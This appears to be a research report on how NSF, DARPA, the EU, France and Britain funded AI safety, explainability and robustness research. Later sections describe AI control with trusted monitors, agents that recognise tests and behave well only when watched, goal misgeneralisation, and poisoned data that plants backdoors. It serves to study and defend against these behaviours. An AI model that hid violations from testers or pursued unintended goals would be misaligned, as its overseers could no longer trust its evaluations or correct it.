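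A professor with no interest in catastrophic risk could therefore apply without changing research topic. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the researchers who won grants came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls) or formal methods (the mathematical checking of software). The report came from a workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania for grant holders and other researchers. Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, had both worked on Assured Autonomy, and each had a part in two of the 11 first-round projects. The partnership seems to have changed the official definition of safety more than it changed who did the research.

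The program may also have raised the status of AI safety research. Private funders were already paying for this work, but a peer-reviewed NSF grant helps a professor's career and makes the topic look respectable to colleagues. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. NSF's share of the money probably came out of funding for other computing research, so the program redirected more research than it added.

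### The money and the projects

In 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, which *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes as the funding for the program's inaugural year. A second round followed in autumn 2024, including $800,000 for the University of Illinois and $400,000 for Georgia Tech's part of a joint project. Another award went to Purdue for testing the software of self-driving vehicles, and CPS-VO, an online community for researchers on cyber-physical systems, lists it as running until September 2027. NSF had planned $10 million a year for two years, so the two rounds together may be close to $20 million, but the amount of the second is unconfirmed.

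The grants were small by DARPA's standards. The smaller kind paid up to $800,000 over at most three years, and the larger kind up to $1.5 million over at most four. A $1.5 million grant spread over four years comes to $375,000 a year, less than half the lowest amount Gunning expected to pay an XAI team.

This table sorts the first round by each project's main problem. Several projects could fit in more than one row.

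| Main problem | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a system in use and adapting it | 4 | Wisconsin; Princeton; Illinois with South Carolina; Pennsylvania with Berkeley |
| Stress testing and verification | 3 | Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta; Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
| Reinforcement learning with safety limits | 2 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
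| Generative models | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |

Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the highest average reward, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose a delivery robot scores 9 on every trip by the long route. It scores 10 on 99 out of 100 trips by the short route and −50 on the other, when it hits something. The short route averages 9.4, so the robot takes it. The Michigan team is working on *distributional* reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of outcomes instead of just the average. With that estimate, the robot can learn to avoid the −50.

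One of Pennsylvania's projects combines reinforcement learning with conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a robot estimates its distance from an obstacle in 99 trials, and engineers rank its errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 0.8 meters, the next error will be at most 0.8 meters with a probability of at least 95 percent, and the robot can keep that much extra clearance. The method works for a neural network of any size because it does not require analyzing the network. The guarantee holds only if the next run resembles the trials, so trials run in sunshine would not cover a run in fog.

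Pennsylvania's other project, led by Nikolai Matni with George Pappas, deals with conditions the designers did not expect. The robot should recognize such conditions, balance staying safe against learning more, and send what it learns back to the designers. Matni told Mallon that designers can learn more about safety from data on a four-legged robot slipping on oil than from hours of it walking on flat ground. He wants a theory for measuring how much more. He was "okay with losing a few robots" if the later ones succeeded. Accepting such losses is reasonable for robots, but people who worry about catastrophic risk are concerned with accidents that nobody gets to learn from.

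### How much was about general-purpose models?

Two first-round projects focused on generative AI. Harvard researchers planned mathematically supported checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. Researchers at UCLA and Illinois studied "sequential generation," producing output piece by piece, as language models do. They wanted algorithms that assess whether the output is safe and enforce limits on it.

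Illinois's second-round award was also about language models. Adams (2024), *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, explains that existing safety measures often rely on people labeling a model's answers, which is slow and varies from person to person. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang want measures that software can compute from the output alone. One such measure is consistency. If a patient asks the same question in several ways and gets different advice, at least some of the advice is probably wrong, and software can detect the disagreement without knowing the right answer. But like the consistency rules in the verification competition, this does not catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

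Including the Illinois award, three of the 14 projects named here deal mainly with general-purpose models. Timing partly explains why there are so few. NSF posted the call three months after ChatGPT's release, and first-round proposals were due three months later. Researchers in control theory and formal methods already had suitable ideas, and the call's emphasis on precise specifications favored them.

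Outside SLES, NSF also gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that lets US researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Academics need this kind of access to do interpretability research on large models, though the grant is not specifically for safety. It is nearly as large as the whole first round of SLES.

Participants in the 2025 workshop wanted to broaden the subject. The organizers invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language, and assigned one of the four working groups to attacks and defenses, which the call had excluded. The participants also argued that government should fund safety research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. They would benefit from such funding, so their argument is not independent evidence of a gap.

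The same researcher can receive both civilian and military funding. According to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis won his SLES grant for learned systems, such as drones, that adjust safely to wind and obstacles. He also has $480,000 from the Army Research Office for algorithms that help autonomous machines make decisions in conflict, including against an intelligent attacker, a kind of adversary that SLES left out.

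### Fairness and the AI institutes

NSF had already shared the cost of an AI program with a private partner in 2019, when it started Fairness in AI with Amazon. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years. The program funded research on whether AI systems treat people fairly, for example whether a lending model rejects equally reliable borrowers from two groups at different rates. NSF chose the projects here too. Amazon sells the kinds of systems that such research might show to be unfair, while Open Philanthropy doesn't sell AI systems but has a strong view about which risks matter most.

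NSF's AI institutes are much larger. In 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven of them, an average of $20 million each, which is as much as it planned to spend on both rounds of SLES. Two of the seven concern trust or security:

- The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland and co-funded by NIST, studies what trust in AI looks like, whether current technical solutions deserve it, and which policies can sustain it. It emphasizes ethics, human rights and participation by communities that AI developers have neglected.
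- The University of California, Santa Barbara, leads the ACTION institute, which develops AI agents that help people defend computer networks. The Department of Homeland Security and IBM share the cost.

An SLES team has to show that a system meets a stated requirement, whereas a TRAILS researcher might ask a community whether it wants a system at all. ACTION also differs from SLES, because its AI mainly protects other systems.

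### Which cancellations touched this field?

NSF now lists its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program as archived. That alone doesn't indicate a loss of interest, because both planned deadlines had passed by January 2024. NSF's partner in its new joint program, AI Forge, is DARPA instead of a philanthropy.

The cancellations began on April 18, 2025, when NSF published a new statement of priorities. *Updates on Priorities* (2025) lists diversity programs, environmental justice and misinformation among the subjects of terminated awards, and names AI as a continuing priority. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for research on AI literacy that evening. NSF gave her no official explanation, and she guessed that the reason was the word "misinformation" in the summary. The same wave of more than 400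 cancellations included grants on deepfakes and disinformation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025).

By May 21, NSF's list of terminated grants had grown to 1,752, worth $1.4 billion, and almost half were in science education, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. *NSF Summary*, by Grant Witness, a group that tracks cancellations, lists 1,043, possibly because courts have restored some grants. It puts 85 of these (8 percent), worth $44.6 million, in computer science, a category that covers far more than AI safety.

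The clearest losses were therefore in research on AI's social effects. For SLES the evidence is indirect:

- **Harvard.** Nearly 200 terminations hit the university, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). It had one first-round SLES project, but AERA's account does not show whether NSF cancelled it.
- **Berkeley.** In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants there, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers say they received none, according to Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*. Berkeley is a partner in two first-round projects, which may or may not be affected. Ross warns that public grant records omit suspensions, so there may be others.
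- **Nebraska and Augusta.** FindGrants, a commercial grants site, has a copy of an NSF summary that closely matches their project and gives an end date of July 2027. This suggests that the project survived.

Their technical subjects did not make these grants completely safe. The summary on FindGrants promises priority for students from underrepresented minorities, although NSF now requires outreach to be open to everyone. Zhao and Zhang offered to reduce "misinformation," meaning a chatbot's false answers. NSF denies having a list of words to avoid, but applicants will probably avoid these terms anyway. Research on fairness is at greater risk. NSF still allows studies that focus on characteristics such as race if the research question requires it, as checking a lending model for racial bias does. But NSF must also decide that the study fits its priorities.

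NSF still makes awards in this area, although Ross says its new grants have slowed to "a trickle." In July 2026 Anita Nikolich's team at the University of Illinois had a three-year, $896,000 grant for VERITAS, a project to protect AI used in science. In Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI*, she describes the danger as a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model whose answers look plausible but are subtly wrong.

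Her team will pilot standard records of where models and datasets came from and how people have changed them. An "AI Assurance Engineer" at a national supercomputing center will scan models, check software and review how much freedom AI agents have. Students will practice spotting poisoned data. The money comes from an NSF cybersecurity program, so it pays for the kind of work that SLES excluded. The project puts existing methods into daily use instead of seeking new guarantees. TrojAI's detectors could be unreliable on unfamiliar models, so the records may prove more useful than the scans.

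## How did regulation become research funding in Europe and the United Kingdom?

The American agencies funded this research without a law on how companies must explain their software or prove it safe. The European Union (EU) developed the law and the research side by side. It gave people rights over automated decisions in 2016, its experts defined trustworthy AI in 2019, and it passed the AI Act in 2024. The European Commission used much of the same vocabulary in its research calls. Two networks it funded have together produced more than 300 papers, but few of the methods clearly help a firm comply with the law, and some projects would have suited almost any call on AI. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its research funding started with a similar vocabulary and has since moved to quite different problems.

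### Is there a right to an explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016, controls what organizations may do with personal data. Under Article 22, an organization may not let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan, unless an exception applies. If the exception is consent or a contract that requires such a decision, the organization must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

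That list does not include an explanation, but a similar list in Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, does. Recitals help judges interpret a law but create no duties of their own. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions but do not specify how much.

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman interpreted the EU rules as creating a right to explanation. They thought that the law could force a complete overhaul of widely used algorithms, and that it made human interpretability urgent for their designers. DARPA had formulated its explainability program the year before, so the European and American demands for explanations seem to have arisen separately.

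Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with a paper whose title states that the right does not exist. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were also doubtful. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they described Article 22 as mainly a right to stop the processing until a human reviews the decision, and called the combination of article and recital a "strange mishmash" that countries might interpret differently.

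*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) sets out the best argument on the other side, which is that people have a right to know the logic involved, so knowing it is one of the "legitimate interests" that Article 22 obliges organizations to protect. According to the paper, even on the strictest reading, people can find out how the system works in general. The dispute was therefore about whether a rejected borrower could learn only that the bank's software considers income, debts and payment history, or also that two unpaid bills had caused her rejection.

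However judges interpret the right, the word "solely" limits it, because a decision may fall outside Article 22 if an employee makes it with the software's help. The equivalent article in the EU's previous data protection law had almost no practical effect, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The same work credits the arguments over the GDPR with getting lawyers and computer scientists to discuss explanations together.

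### From a legal argument to a method

One product of that discussion was the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They still denied that the GDPR contained a binding right to explanation, but thought organizations could give useful explanations without disclosing how their models worked.

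A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. To find one, software looks for an altered set of data *x′* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f* is the model and *y′* is the result the person wanted. The first term penalizes a prediction that is far from *y′*. The second measures how far the altered data are from the real data. Raising λ puts more weight on reaching the wanted result relative to staying close to the real data.

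Suppose a lender's score is twice the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros, minus three for every unpaid bill, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. An applicant who earns €2,000 and has two unpaid bills scores −2 and is refused. The score would have been 0 with an income of €3,000, or 1 with only one unpaid bill. Either change would have led to acceptance, so both explanations are true. Which one is "closest" depends on how *d* weighs €1,000 against one bill. Someone has to choose that weighting, and a lender could choose the explanation that makes it look best.

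The method avoids Rudin's objection that a simple copy of a model may misdescribe it, because the software tests each change on the real model. The answer is accurate but incomplete. The search resembles the one an attacker uses to build an adversarial example, except that the borrower needs a change she can understand.

Eight years later the EU's highest court endorsed something very similar. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the customer has a right to an explanation of how the decision was made, including which personal data were used and how. The court thought it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.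 Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling resolves much of the 2016 dispute in Goodman and Flaxman's favor, although the court relied on the right to information about the logic involved and not on Article 22's safeguards. The court's press release doesn't mention the 2017 paper, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the research influenced the judges. Still, computer scientists can already run a method that is close to what the law requires.

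### From guidelines to duties

In April 2019 a group of 52 experts appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines were voluntary. They defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
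- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turned several of these into legal duties. Most of them apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety feature in a machine. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

| Article | Duty | Closest research problem |
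|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The provider makes the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supplies instructions that cover its limits | Explainability |
| 14, human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can notice faults, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it | Appropriate trust |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The provider makes the system resilient to errors and attackers | Robustness, adversarial examples and backdoors |
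| 86, right to explanation | The deployer tells an affected person what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision | Explanations for people without training |

Article 13 is less demanding than its title suggests. The European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable." Much of the duty concerns the instructions, so a firm can meet much of it with a well-written manual. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers can use backup plans to achieve robustness, much like the fallback controllers in DARPA's Assured Autonomy. The article also requires providers to address attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate, so it overlaps heavily with GARD and TrojAI.

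Article 86 goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, not just fully automated ones. The Commission's original proposal did not include the article, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC takes some of the credit for the article's inclusion.

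None of the duties in Articles 13 to 15 applies yet. A July 2026 law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, but that article depends on the postponed chapters' definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before those dates.

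### How the vocabulary reached the calls

The earliest relevant call in CORDIS, the Commission's public record of its research programmes, is *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, written before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The call described trustworthy AI as "the trademark for AI 'made in Europe'" and expressed concern about keeping researchers on the continent. Its subjects included explainable, unbiased and verifiable AI, as well as robots and computer hardware. The Commission's motive at this stage was at least as much industrial as legal.

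Two later calls were more closely tied to the law. Applications for the first, *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, closed in October 2021, six months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission encouraged applicants to propose standardization methods "in support of the Commission regulatory framework." The second, the 2024 call *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, had a budget of €15 million, according to the funding database DevelopmentAid.

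| Subject | AI Act | 2021 call | 2024 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Clear enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Better understanding by users, "and therefore increasing trust" | "Adequate, meaningful and complete," when relevant |
| Performance | The provider states the accuracy it tested and what could affect it | "Guaranteed/verifiable," with confidence levels | An "acceptable loss in accuracy and efficiency" as the price of the other aims |
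| Unfamiliar conditions | As much resilience to errors as possible | Systems that adapt to new situations | Systems that predict when their safe conditions no longer hold |
| Human control | People can override or stop the system | Human-in-the-loop methods as one option among many | A signal to the user when the system reaches its limits |

The calls and the Act share subjects, but the calls are often more ambitious. Their goals include mathematical guarantees of performance, which no article requires and which current tools can provide only for small networks. They also include complete explanations of a system's output, which the Act does not require either. That goal fits poorly with Miller's finding that people expect a couple of relevant causes.

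The Act treats trust more carefully than the 2021 call does. The call presents greater trust as a natural benefit of greater understanding and does not address whether that trust is appropriate. Article 14 of the Act warns that people may rely too much on a system.

In the 2024 call, the Commission also acknowledged that current methods normally cannot explain the output of generative AI systems. A firm that builds a high-risk recruitment tool on a language model will therefore have to make the tool's output interpretable without a reliable technique for doing so.

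### Two networks

TAILOR was one of four networks that the Commission chose under the earliest call. Linköping University in Sweden led it from 2020 to 2024. According to its first report on CORDIS, TAILOR had 54 partners in 20 countries, around 100 other laboratories joined its wider network, and it produced more than 100 scientific articles in the first 18 months. It also published a research roadmap and a *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, ran a fund for research visits, and held workshops on AI in public services, transport and health care.

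Science|Business reported in *Horizon 2020-funded call will go to up to four networks* that the Commission suggested up to €12 million per network, with €48 million for all four. If TAILOR got the full amount and divided it equally, each partner would have had about €55,000 a year, which might have paid for one junior researcher. That is less than a tenth of the smallest annual award Gunning expected to make to an XAI team. So TAILOR could connect groups that already had money but could hardly create new ones. Only about 14 of its first 100 or so articles had authors from two or more partners, although the pandemic had stopped people from travelling.

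The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) was smaller and more closely tied to the law. It had 26 founding members, and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany coordinated it from September 2022 to August 2026, including a one-year extension. The EU paid about €7.4 million, and Britain and Switzerland added about €2.5 million for their own institutions, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022).

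The expert group's influence is clear in ELSA's plan on CORDIS, where two of the three research programmes, "technical robustness and safety" and "human agency and oversight," have the same names as headings in the 2019 guidelines. ELSA's research agenda also has a section on the AI Act. By February 2024 its members had written more than 120 papers, tried to make security tests more reliable, and interviewed people about the social and technical assumptions behind AI certification (CORDIS, *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*). They had also opened a public platform where researchers can compete on shared data. By April 2026 they had written more than 200 papers, and ELSA says 80 percent of these appeared in leading venues.

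Those numbers are weak evidence of ELSA's effect because its members were already productive researchers. ELSA was built on ELLIS, an existing association of leading European machine-learning groups. The competition platform and the interviews are better evidence, because individual laboratories have little reason to organize either.

### Certification in France

France approached the subject through industry. Its national programme Confiance.ai ran from 2021 to 2024 with a budget of about €45 million. The research institute IRT SystemX coordinated it, and the founding partners included Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo, as well as public research bodies such as Inria.

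These companies make aircraft, cars and braking systems, so they faced the certification problem behind Assured Autonomy regardless of the AI Act. The partners therefore worked on industrial examples, such as software that inspects welds, and published engineering methods and software tools for building and checking such systems. DARPA had a similar aim, but in this programme the companies that needed the evidence helped choose the problems. University researchers took part mostly as specialists working on problems set by others. The programme had about six times ELSA's EU funding, which suggests that certification can be a stronger motive for research spending than the rights of the people affected.

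### Britain: from trustworthy machines to dangerous models

UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, started the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme in 2020 with £33 million. A hub at Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London coordinated it. Other universities led "nodes," each with its own subject:

- trust (Heriot-Watt)
- resilience (York)
- security (Lancaster)
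- governance and regulation (Edinburgh)
- functionality (Bristol)
- verifiability (King's College London)

The subjects of the British research would have been familiar to the Commission's expert group, even though Britain had left the EU and had no AI statute for the research to serve. The shared vocabulary had spread among researchers, many of whom worked on both British and EU projects. Oxford was in the EU-funded networks TAILOR and ELSA, and Lancaster was in ELSA and led a British node. This weakens the case that EU law alone put these subjects on the research agenda.

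Since 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has funded research on the risks that concern its staff, who test advanced AI models. Its first scheme covered harm to society, including deepfakes and failures in important services. The Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, added "control", alignment and safeguards against misuse. Control research looks for ways to prevent damage by an AI agent that may be working against its developers. One approach is to have a second, trusted model check each action before the agent carries it out. The larger Alignment Project, announced in 2025, funds research on making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

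A researcher on the earlier programme might have asked when a drone operator should rely on a drone. The institute's grant holders are more likely to ask what a capable model could help a criminal do, or whether the model is concealing something. The words "trustworthy" and "explainable" matter much less in this work, which often involves no user whose trust is at stake. Companies that build the models also help fund the research, which gives the institute access and money but ties part of the agenda to the firms it examines.

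### Did anyone produce methods that help a firm comply?

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tested how well black-box methods of the same family as LIME match the Act's requirements. Experts judged the properties of each method, and the researchers combined those judgments into a score for how well the method might support a particular legal requirement. They report a "persistent gap" between the methods and the law, which leaves practitioners without clear guidance.

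The scores depend on the experts' opinions, and nobody checked them against a regulator's decision, because the duties don't apply yet. Still, the conclusion fits the text of the law. If a bank uses a scoring tool and a clerk makes the final decision, LIME can estimate which details raised or lowered the applicant's score, which helps with the "main elements of the decision" under Article 86. But the bank also has to explain whether the clerk followed, overruled or ignored the score, and research on the model can't show that.

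*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* argues more broadly that if a law relies on explanations that are often wrong or misleading, compliance may become a formality. The fraud analysts at Feedzai did not make better decisions when they saw explanations, which is a reason to take this concern seriously. Feedzai could presumably still have used the same explanations to show that its system was transparent.

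Researchers also lacked a clear target. Firms need technical standards that define "sufficiently transparent" or "robust" in practice. In a 2021 call, the Commission encouraged applicants to contribute to standardization, and nine projects under that call formed a group that promised to do so. Five years later, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the late arrival of standards as one reason for amending the Act. The research did not prevent the delay, but this isn't proof that the projects failed, because standards bodies negotiate slowly for reasons that have little to do with universities.

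### New names for old work?

A skeptic would say that the calls mostly relabeled work researchers were already doing, and the 2021 call is good evidence for this. Applicants had to choose one of five research areas, only one of which was devoted to transparency. Two others were "greener AI," meaning models that need less data and electricity, and AI that runs on small sensors. A team could work on either under the heading of trustworthy AI without addressing any duty in the Act.

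In June 2026 HaDEA, the Commission's agency for health and digital research, presented six projects in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026). One of them, TURING, builds generative models that simulate physical systems such as turbulence and weather. Reliable simulations are valuable, but they are only loosely connected to problems like a borrower being refused a loan. TAILOR's proposal on CORDIS claimed that combining learning, optimization and reasoning was "the only way" to achieve trustworthiness. Researchers had been trying to combine learning with reasoning for decades before the Commission used the phrase "trustworthy AI."

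Regulation does seem to have shaped the subject of other projects. FAITH, another of the six, is developing a way to assess how trustworthy a system is throughout its life, which resembles the work a provider will have to do. TRUST-ML studies neural networks for electricity grids. Its description on CORDIS gives "emerging EU verification standards" as the reason for testing them, though the mathematics comes from the existing field of network verification.

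The skeptic's account therefore fits the large networks better than the small projects, because a laboratory in a network could continue its usual work and report the papers. A small project that started from a legal duty had less freedom to do that. The clearest case of law changing research, the counterfactual explanation, grew out of an argument among lawyers and computer scientists about what the GDPR meant, not out of a network or a small project. That was three years before TAILOR began.

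## What does AI Forge ask universities to study?

AI Forge asks universities to work on 15 problems in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. It deals mainly with large general-purpose models and agents, which the earlier programs mostly took up late or not at all. Several of the problems are familiar from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge on June 1, 2026, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST. The sponsors have since invited a first round of proposals but have not announced any awards. They argue that companies neglect these problems because solving them isn't profitable, which seems true of only some of the 15.

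### From one sentence to 15 challenges

The program began as a recommendation in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a technology program on the three subjects with CAISI and NSF. The plan's reason, quoted in Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*, is that engineers know in general how language models work but often can't explain a particular output, which makes the models hard to use when lives are at stake. The recommendation did not oblige DARPA to act.

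In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. According to DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, they reached consensus on the challenges. The guide does not name the companies, and its account of the workshop mentions no universities. Before XAI, DARPA had spent a year surveying researchers. This time the companies that sell AI and the agencies that buy it agreed on the problems before the researchers who were to solve them saw the list. The sponsors plan to revise the list every six months.

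| Thrust | Challenge | What researchers should work out |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal interpretability | Which internal mechanisms cause a decision |
| | Long-horizon failures | Why a system failed after many steps, without looking inside it |
| | Automated interpretability | How software can write explanations for different users and check that they are true |
| | Agents | How to trace an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory |
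| | Scientific discovery | How to judge AI research when the AI knows more than the judges |
| Control | Steerability | How to build models that follow intent and ask when unsure |
| | Provenance | How to record where each part of a system came from, including parts that other AI systems wrote |
| | Sandboxing | How to limit what an untrusted agent can do and which data it can move |
| | Runtime control | How to correct or pause an agent while it works |
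| | Predictive evaluation | How to run tests that predict behavior in real use |
| Robustness | Compromised training data | How to train safely on data that may contain sabotage |
| | Adaptive adversaries | How to resist attackers, including AI systems, that keep probing |
| | Multi-agent systems | How a group of agents can keep working when an attacker controls some of them |
| | Continual learning | How a system can learn in the field without an enemy corrupting it |
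| | Benchmarks | How to measure robustness well enough for certification |

DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making the behavior, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. This includes both explanations for users, which were XAI's goal, and the study of a model's internal workings. Its definition of AI control is broader still, covering "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent." Britain's AI Security Institute uses the term more narrowly, for preventing damage by an agent that may be working against its developers. Under DARPA's definition, most alignment research is control research too, so a team could win a control award for making a model trustworthy. The sandboxing challenge is closer to the British meaning, because researchers must assume that the agent may not be trustworthy.

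In one challenge, DARPA also starts from the debatable position that the military benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks, so researchers have to make it secure. Nine years earlier, DARPA had launched Assured Autonomy partly because nobody knew how to certify a machine that keeps learning after it has been tested.

### Which part of the model caused the decision?

Many interpretability methods show only that some part of a model is active when the model makes a certain decision. DARPA wants to know which parts cause the decision, how they will behave under stress, and how the model's logic shifts during use. An operator with that knowledge could predict a failure instead of explaining it afterwards.

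Suppose a model reads shipping records and flags suspicious cargo. Researchers find an internal signal that seems to represent a particular port and is strong in 90 percent of flagged records. The model may be relying on the port. Or the signal may merely accompany something else, such as a missing invoice. Researchers can find out by intervening, a technique called activation patching:

1. They run the model on a record that it flags, with a score of 0.9, and on a similar record that it passes.
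2. They repeat the first run but replace the port signal with its value from the second, leaving everything else alone.
3. They compare the scores. If the score falls to 0.2, the signal was causing the flag. If it falls only to 0.88, the signal had little effect.

A small effect isn't conclusive, because another part of the model may make up for the missing signal. Testing the parts in pairs would reveal some of these backups, but a model with a million parts has about 500 billion pairs. The result also holds only for the kinds of records the researchers tested, whereas DARPA wants predictions about untested conditions. The basic technique already exists, so the challenge is largely to make it work at scale and in new conditions.

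Automation might solve the scale problem, but DARPA warns that it could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. The polished explanations in the earlier example of the analyst and her alerts carry the same risk. DARPA also sees causal methods as a way to extract scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data.

### When a model learns the wrong goal

The steerability challenge is about what DARPA calls "failures of intent," in which software does the wrong thing without having an ordinary bug. One of the two causes DARPA gives is goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what people want, as with a cleaning robot that covers its camera.

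The second is goal misgeneralization. A drone might be trained to fly home when its battery runs low. Its reward is correct, because it counts only safe returns to base. But in training the base is always the only place with landing lights, so the drone may instead have learned to fly to landing lights, and its behavior in training would look the same. If so, when its battery runs low near a lit enemy airfield, it will fly there skillfully.

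DARPA's wording fits this case poorly because it describes a learned capability that "fails catastrophically" in a new situation, while the drone's capability works perfectly. Alignment researchers normally use the term for the drone's kind of failure, in which a system keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. The difference matters because a competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down.

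DARPA wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. A simple rule shows what this requires. If a mistake costs *L*, a question costs *c*, and the model has probability *p* of being right, it should ask whenever

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If the penalty is 1,000 for a mistake and 5 for a question, the model should ask unless it is at least 99.5 percent sure. If it reports 99.9 percent confidence but is right only 90 percent of the time, it calculates an expected penalty of 1 and goes ahead, although the true expected penalty is 100. The model's confidence therefore has to be accurate, which is hardest to achieve in unfamiliar conditions.

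The drone would still fail even if its confidence about flying were accurate, because it sees landing lights as usual and nothing lowers that confidence. It would need to be uncertain about which goal its trainers meant, which is harder to teach. DARPA suggests further training, adjusting a model's internal signals directly, and building in estimates of uncertainty. It wants these safeguards inside the model because it considers external guardrails brittle.

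### Tests that a model can recognize

The predictive evaluation challenge starts from the observation that an agent's test results do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Test material may have leaked into the training data, and a capable agent may learn to recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 80 percent of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will see violations in only 2 percent of trials. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a set of trials with no violations. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 trials without a violation would put the true rate below about 1 percent. If the agent recognized 240 of those trials, only the other 60 are informative, and the limit rises to 5 percent. The testers usually won't know how many trials the agent recognized.

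DARPA wants testers to intervene instead of just observing. They might change the conditions or suddenly disrupt the environment and record how the agent responds. The benchmarks should keep changing so that they stay difficult as the systems improve, and red teams should look for deception and for "goal drift," a gradual change in what the agent pursues. DARPA also asks for estimates of rare catastrophic failures, which may not show up in an average score.

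The test results are to go into an assurance case, as in Assured Autonomy, along with evidence from interpretability, monitoring and containment. Combining them makes sense because a behavioral test can't establish by itself that the agent didn't recognize it as a test. If researchers could find the internal signal for "this is a test", they would know which results to discount, so progress on this challenge may depend on progress on the causal one.

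### Training data that nobody can check

TrojAI looked for backdoors in finished models, while AI Forge's challenge on compromised data assumes that nobody can verify the data. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of an internet-scale dataset, and that a very small, constant number of manipulated files can be enough to plant a backdoor.

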